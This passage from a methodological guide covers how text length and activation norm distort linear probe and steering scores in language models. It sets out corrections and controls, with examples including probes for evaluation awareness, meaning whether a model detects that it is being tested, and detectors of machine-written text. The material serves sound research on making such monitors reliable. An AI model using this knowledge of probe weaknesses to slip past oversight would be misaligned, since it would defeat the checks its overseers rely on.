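Conversations get longer with every turn, so a trend over turns is also a trend over length. Martorell and Bianchi averaged raw projections over each response and found significant changes between turns 1 and 10 in 28 of 32 combinations of model and concept. On average, wellbeing fell by 0.63 standard deviations, interest by 0.51 and focus by 0.33, while impulsivity rose by 0.64. Much of the change happened between turns 1 and 2. From turn 2 to turn 10, wellbeing fell by only 0.17 standard deviations, and the change in focus was no longer significant.

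These trends could be real changes in the tone of the responses or effects of the growing context. A position effect would produce a fast early change that then levels off, but so could differences in content between the first reply and later ones. A useful baseline would keep the response fixed and replace the earlier turns with neutral ones of the same token count. If the score stayed the same, the content of the earlier turns would not explain the trend.

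In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of conversation along a direction that runs from a model's average activation when playing many other characters to its average activation as its usual assistant self. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind, with three models and three simulated users. Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI drifted away from it. Writing conversations were mostly stable too, and Anthropic's summary of the work groups them with coding, although Gemma 2 27B drifted somewhat on writing tasks.

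The comparison matches the number of turns, and the simulated users were told to keep most messages within two sentences. Lu and colleagues don't mention matching response lengths, so a coding conversation and a therapy-like one could have very different token counts by turn 10. The averages for late turns also include only the conversations that lasted that long, so they may reflect a different mix of topics than early turns.

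The projection appears to be a raw dot product, because the paper scales its steering vectors by the average activation norm but describes no division by the norm when measuring drift. The lack of normalization probably matters less than response length, since the norms of generated tokens vary little in most chat models, but Gemma is worth checking separately.

Length alone is still unlikely to explain the main result. Coding conversations also accumulate context, but their projections hardly drift. The content of the latest user message also explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's projection. The size of the gap between areas is less certain. Plotting the projection against the number of tokens so far, instead of the turn number, would show how much of the gap remains at equal length.

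### When matching removes the concept

Matching baselines by length removes real signal if the concept itself makes texts longer. Suppose apologies score 2.4 above neutral messages on average, but only 1.6 above neutral messages of the same length. The other 0.8 is a real part of the difference if apologies are longer because people add explanations and expressions of regret, but not if they are longer only because of a standard footer. Someone has to read the extra text to tell these cases apart.

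Matching also selects unusual texts. If apologies average 200 tokens and neutral messages 100, both with a standard deviation of 50, the matched texts will be around 150 tokens long, which is short for an apology and long for a neutral message. If the strength of an apology correlates at 0.5 with its length, the matched apologies will be about half a standard deviation weaker than the average apology.

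This selection can be severe. Devbunova's chat messages had a median length of 113 characters before matching, but the matched sample had to follow the length distribution of the benchmark questions, whose median was 248. Nabi started with 7,973 reasoning problems and kept 200. A threshold chosen on samples like these may not work on ordinary chat messages or typical math problems.

Readers can see how much of the difference depends on length if a paper reports it both before and after matching. The median token count of the texts in each comparison also shows what length of text the matched result describes. If the difference almost disappears after matching, the next step is to find out whether the texts were longer because of the concept or because of how they were collected.

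## Combining the corrections and checking the result

Dividing by the norm, centering, whitening and matched baselines each leave some length effects, so a score often needs more than one of them. Their order matters because some corrections change what later ones can do. Each added correction also increases the risk of removing the concept, so the finished score needs tests for both remaining nuisance effects and loss of the concept's signal.

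### The order of operations

This order works for most scores:

1. Drop the outlier tokens, from the reference texts as well as from the texts to be scored.
2. Estimate the position means on separate reference texts, then the covariance around those means if whitening is needed.
3. Apply the same corrections to the contrasting examples and estimate v again from the results.
4. Score each token, and divide by a norm or a spread if the use requires it.
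5. Pool the token scores, and subtract the score of a matched baseline if there is one.

Handling outliers comes first because a single one can dominate a mean or a covariance matrix. Centering before whitening changes the covariance that whitening uses. In case A (offset), only length varies within a class, so centering reduces the within-class covariance to zero, and whitening with a ridge of 1 then leaves v unchanged. In real data, whitening after centering mainly discounts features that vary at a fixed position, such as topic and style.

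Step 3 makes it easy to whiten twice by accident. Whitened activations are Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), and a difference of means computed from them is Σ^(−1/2) times the original difference. Their dot product already contains the full Σ⁻¹, so v needs no further multiplication.

Keeping the fitting and evaluation data separate matters most for steps that use the labels. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, selected the single neurons that best distinguished a concept. In one model, the gap between concept texts and other texts was about 6 standard deviations on the texts used for selection and about 2 on new ones. Steps that ignore the labels seem less risky. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models represent who wrote a text, keeping validation texts out of the standardization step changed the separation by only 0.03 standard deviations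 on average. This is a mild test, because the validation texts were used only to choose one setting and the final test texts were separate either way.

Corrections can also overlap. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) center a concept's mean by subtracting the average of all concept means, then project the result onto the directions where the target concept varies more than other concepts do. They tested the vectors on AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates from 0 to 2 how well a text expresses a concept while staying fluent and on task. Projection raised the score of a plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points, but raised that of a centered one by only 0.17 to 0.19. Using both corrections worked best in all three models.

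Some combinations are redundant. For raw scores, centering adds nothing to a comparison with a matched baseline read at the same position.

### Centering and cosine in either order

Centering and cosine give different scores depending on which is applied first. The table shows case A's scores for both orders and for two alternatives.

| Text | Cosine, then subtract neutral mean | Center, then cosine | Center, then divide by original norm | Center, then divide by spread |
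|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Short concept | 0.147 | 0.8 | 0.153 | 2 |
| Long neutral | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Long concept | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.077 | 2 |

Centering before computing the cosine turns both neutral texts into (0, 0, 0), which has no direction and therefore no cosine. The cosine is also unreliable for texts near the mean. A neutral text at (1.1, 1, 10) becomes (0.1, 0, 0) and gets a cosine of 0.8, the same as a text with 20 times as much of the concept. A neutral text at (0.9, 1, 10) gets −0.8.

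Real activations vary in thousands of dimensions and are rarely this close to the mean. When the average pairwise cosine is 0.62, as in the Qwen3-8B dialogues, global centering leaves a typical activation with √(1 − 0.62) ≈ 62% of its norm. The danger is greatest at template tokens, where the position mean can account for nearly the whole activation.

Researchers subtract a baseline either before or after taking the cosine. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean over 20,000 sentences from each token's activation, takes the cosine with v, and averages over tokens. Because this centering is global, a position offset remains. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) takes the cosine first and then subtracts the score of a response written under a neutral persona. This order avoids dividing by very small norms, but it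 still shrinks the difference between the scores if longer texts have larger norms.

Dividing the centered score by the original norm, as in v · (h − μₜ)/‖h‖, also avoids tiny denominators. It removes the scale effect in case B, where both concept texts score 0.153, but in case A it lowers the long text's score just as the cosine does. Dividing by the standard deviation of neutral scores at that position gives 2 for every concept text in both cases. This is better if the spread changes only because of scale.

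### Choosing by use

| Use | What has to stay the same | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking texts of equal length | The order of scores | Raw projection or cosine |
| Ranking texts of different lengths | The neutral mean | Centered score |
| Fixed alarm threshold | The neutral mean and spread | Centered score divided by the spread |
| Curve over conversation turns | The neutral mean and the unit | Score centered on conversations that don't drift |
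| Comparing layers or models | The unit | Concept gap in neutral standard deviations, or AUROC |

An alarm threshold is more demanding than a ranking, because the false alarm rate changes even if only the spread of the scores does. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives this rate for detectors of AI-written text that average a score over n tokens, which makes the spread fall as 1/√n. If the mean stays constant, the formula implies that a threshold with 5% false alarms at 200 tokens gives 21% at 50 tokens and 30% at 20. But for the detector the paper tested, a threshold set on long texts was too strict for short ones, presumably because the mean for human text also changed with length. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured.

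Taking the highest score in a text makes the problem worse. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) splits documents into windows and flags a document if any window exceeds the threshold. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows triggers a false alarm 98% of the time. If the windows were independent, keeping the document rate to 5% would require a rate of about 0.013% per window. In the paper's tests, false alarms at a fixed threshold rose as documents got longer even though the AUROC stayed high, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a threshold is reliable.

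Cosine similarity is risky for tracking a concept over turns because growing context can dilute the cosine and make the concept appear to fade. Plotting the centered score alongside the cosine shows whether a trend depends on which score is used.

Raw units are unsuitable for comparing models. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With raw vectors, a fixed layer and strength, and a simple measure of the target word's probability, the effect rose steadily with model size. But the raw vectors' norms ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. The researchers then set the strength as a fraction of the activation norm, chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, and compared the target word with a control word. With these changes, the slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval of −0.11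 to 0.73, which includes zero.

Wu and colleagues may overstate their case when they call the original trend an artifact of several choices combined. When they kept the raw units and fixed layer but used the better measure, the slope was 0.22, no larger than the corrected slope. Their corrections show only that the trend isn't established, so it may still exist.

Projections onto different directions in one model can also differ in scale. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found very different scales for raw projections onto persona traits, and rescaled each trait separately. Prompt length also influenced the scores, and a fixed rescaling can't correct for that.

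### How much of the length effect remains

Dividing the change in the neutral average from short to long texts by the mean concept gap makes corrections with different units comparable. The ratio of the concept gap in long texts to the gap in short texts shows whether the signal has kept its size.

| Score | Length shift ÷ mean gap, case A | Long gap ÷ short gap, case A | Length shift ÷ mean gap, case B | Long gap ÷ short gap, case B |
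|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| Cosine | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Per-position centering | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Whitening (full, within-class) | 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 2.00 |

Centering is guaranteed to give zeros here because the means come from the same neutral texts being scored. On new neutral texts, the shift would include the error in those means.

With many texts, the same check is to correlate the score with token count and with the norm, separately for concept and neutral texts. Pooling the classes can hide an effect. For the cosine scores in case A, the pooled correlation with length is 0.08, although neutral scores rise by 33% and concept scores fall by 9%. A plot is also necessary, because a score that rises and then falls with length can have a correlation of zero.

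A shift of half the gap puts the average long neutral text on a threshold halfway between the short groups, so the limit should be much lower. A tenth of the gap is a reasonable default. The score fails if the confidence interval for the shift extends beyond the limit, even if the estimate is within it.

A score can pass this check without measuring the concept. A random number assigned to each text is uncorrelated with length and norm on average, but it carries no information about the concept. A real direction can also fail this way. In case A, the unit vector along (0, 10, −4) gives all four texts a score of −2.79, so its length shift and concept gap are both exactly zero.

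### Classifiers that see only length or only norm

The next check is whether token count alone can separate the concept texts from the neutral ones. A high AUROC indicates a fault in the test set rather than the score, because any score that still contains length will look good on it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found an AUROC of 0.595 from length alone on a common test set for evaluation awareness, and 0.799 on harmful and harmless instructions used to study refusal. A classifier based on counts of individual words reached 0.993 on both, so matching these texts on length would still leave obvious differences between the groups.

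If the test set can't be improved, one check is to compare a classifier that uses only length with one that uses length and the score. The score fails if adding it doesn't improve predictions on held-out texts. The comparison should also include other surface features. *Represented but misread* used 14 surface features, including text length, sentence length and punctuation.

A norm-only classifier that beats chance on texts of equal length is instead a warning against dividing by the norm.

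### Random and content-free directions

A score can separate two sets of texts even if v has nothing to do with the concept. The control is to run meaningless directions through the same pipeline, with the same corrections, pooling and choice of layer.

The simplest control is a random unit vector, but it is a weak test because random directions barely overlap with any fixed one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept direction from activations reduced the separation between concept texts and other texts by 66.3% on average, over 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, as expected.

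Shuffling the examples' labels before computing v is a harder test. If n examples with covariance Σ are split at random into two equal groups, the difference between the group means has covariance 4Σ/n. Directions computed from shuffled labels therefore tend to point where activations vary most, which is also where a strong length effect would be.

Noël applied this control to published evaluation-awareness probes for four Qwen2.5 models. The original direction came from pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter, so Noël generated 200 content-free directions by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. The published statistic was how far the AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5. Across the four models and two prompt formats, the content-free average was 70% to 116% of the published value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value of 0.190 was below the content-free average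 in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). No model exceeded its content-free average by two standard deviations in both formats, though one did in one format and two others did in the other.

The random-direction test in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* seems to contradict this. The paper built a direction from 16 prompt pairs in each of six models and tested it on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. Random directions had an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer, whereas the peaks mentioned earlier were above 0.7.

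Much of the difference comes from how the two studies summarize random directions. The AUROCs of a direction and its opposite add up to 1, so the average over random directions is 0.5 however easy the texts are to separate. Noël instead measures how far each AUROC is from 0.5, above or below, and takes the largest value over layers. The honesty-benchmark study does report a narrow spread around 0.5, which would be evidence that arbitrary directions don't separate its texts. But the way it seeds its random numbers suggests it may have averaged several directions per run, which would narrow the spread.

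Noël also gives a formula for how well a random direction should do at one layer. If δ is the difference between the class means and tr Σ is the total variance within the classes,

d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr Σ, and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the normal distribution function. A squared difference of only 6% of the total variance gives an AUROC of 0.57. Noël's measurements predicted 0.570, and random directions actually reached 0.599.

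A score passes this check only if its AUROC clearly exceeds those of the shuffled directions, for example by being higher than 95% of them. The sign and layer have to be chosen the same way for the original direction and the shuffled ones.

### A planted nuisance

Planting a nuisance in the data creates a test with a known right answer. Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built one training set with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one group. They compared the steering vectors from the two sets.

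| Method | Score, balanced topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with planted topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering on the average of all concept means | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Centering and projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Centering, with the known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 | – |

A cosine of 0.849 means that topic made up 72% of the squared norm of the centered vector. Centering lost 46% of its score, while the full method lost 12% without using any topic labels. This is good evidence that contrasting a concept's variation with that of other concepts can remove a nuisance that centering on a global mean leaves in. However, the test measured steering with topic as the nuisance, and the result could be different for a score that reads a concept or a nuisance that grows along a text.

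The same method works for length. It adds the difference between the average activations of long and short neutral texts to the activations of new short texts. The difference is computed from texts that were not used to fit the corrections. In case A, adding (0, 4, 10) changes the raw score by 2.4 and the whitened score by 0.08. The score fails if the change exceeds the limit chosen for the length shift.

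This version of the test doesn't fairly evaluate per-position centering, which removes what is typical of a position. A vector added to a few texts at an unchanged position isn't typical, so it stays in the score. A fair test adds a vector that depends only on position to every activation, in both the reference and test texts, and then refits the whole pipeline. For any linear score, centering then removes the added vector exactly, apart from differences in which texts reach each position.

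### A planted dose of the concept

A good score should also recover a known amount of the concept equally well at every length. One way to test this is to add a multiple of a concept direction to the activations of neutral texts. Which scores can pass depends on the unit of this dose. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a fixed fraction of the typical norm at a layer, so every token gets the same dose. Xenos and colleagues use a fraction of each token's own norm. The table shows how much each score rises when each kind of dose is added to the concept coordinate of the neutral texts in case A.

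| Dose | Score | Rise, short text | Rise, long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Raw | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 units | Cosine | 0.147 | 0.075 |
| 20% of the token's norm | Raw | 1.62 | 3.30 |
| 20% of the token's norm | Cosine | 0.149 | 0.150 |

A fixed dose suits claims about the amount of the concept, and a relative dose suits claims about its share of the activation. Choosing between them after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

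Adding a fixed dose to a single token always raises a linear score of that token by the same amount, the dot product of the dose with the scoring direction, so equal recovery is guaranteed. The test is informative when a score involves division, a maximum, or an average over tokens. For example, planting the dose in only five tokens shows how much a mean dilutes it in a long text.

The vector should be injected at the layer where the score is read. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that an injected vector's projection decays exponentially over later layers, so injecting it earlier would test the model's response as well as the score.

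Planting a signal at several doses gives a detection limit. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used this method to check whether a probe found little trace of a model's final answer only because it was insensitive. In both models tested, a signal planted at a tenth of the full dose produced a stronger reading than the real activations. The probe could therefore detect such a signal, but the model might represent its answer along a different direction. Planting a signal along v likewise can't show that v represents the concept. Inserting the same concept sentences into neutral texts of different lengths, as in the constructed financial paragraphs described earlier, avoids this problem.

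### Concept gap and AUROC at each length

The results of the planted tests need to be confirmed on real texts not used in any earlier step. These texts are best divided into length bins, with both classes in each, so that the concept gap, the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold can be reported for each bin. Kramár and colleagues similarly report their cyberattack probes' error rates separately for short and long inputs.

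Short texts contain less evidence, so a lower AUROC on them isn't necessarily a failure. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained a separate probe for each text length, so no probe had to work across lengths. One type of probe still had an AUROC of only 0.850 at 25 characters, compared with 0.997 at 400. A false-alarm rate that changes with length, or a gap that reverses in some length bin, is a clearer sign of a length problem.

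Each bin also needs enough texts. With 50 concept texts, 50 neutral texts and an AUROC of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.09, so a drop from 0.84 to 0.76 between two such bins may be sampling noise.

### Transfer to new templates

A direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts that produced it. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, put them in front of identical tasks, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

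The choice of wording also affected conclusions about models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe statistic and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the combination. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the statistic.

A correlation over four models is very noisy, so both signs would be likely by chance. But the slopes for the 36 combinations were largely the same on separate halves of the test items, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set, which is convincing evidence that wording affects the slope. Noël repeated the experiment on Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models and again found both signs, although the share of variance due to the model differed a lot between families. The paper estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine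 wordings, even if the models differ as much as published results suggest.

The practical test is to build v from some templates and score texts in others. The score fails if the gap disappears or reverses, as happened to Devbunova's first probe when chat messages were rewritten as benchmark questions. Averaging over tokens produced another reversal in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In the middle layers of Nemotron-49B, the AUROC on the honesty benchmark was about 0.3, and a threshold set on math and trivia questions misclassified most of the new prompts. The direction separated both sets of prompts from ordinary use, but with opposite signs.

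### Agreement with behavior and steering

The last check compares the score with something outside the activations, such as human ratings or what the model writes. In the same six-model study, a judge rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The weak correlations between probe score and rating noted earlier peaked above those of random directions in only two of the six models, at 0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 in Olmo3-7B. The judge gave at least 93.9% of responses a zero in every model, so there was little variation to predict. The results therefore don't confirm the score, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

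Steering along the same direction gave a more positive result, raising the average rating by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, though only by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B.

Steering experiments need their own random controls, because any large enough vector can disturb a model. *CogBias* (2026) steered two models along directions for cognitive biases and along 100 random directions of the same norm. It could not distinguish the effects of the bias directions from those of the random ones in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, random directions shifted the smallest Llama model's ratings of its own state by up to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 9.

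One random direction isn't enough for this comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction lowered the rate of the target behavior by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The learned direction still passed, moving the rate in the intended directions by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

A score fails the steering check if its direction changes the target behavior no more than random directions of equal norm do. For a whitened score, this check should use the plain difference of means v (see the section on whitening).
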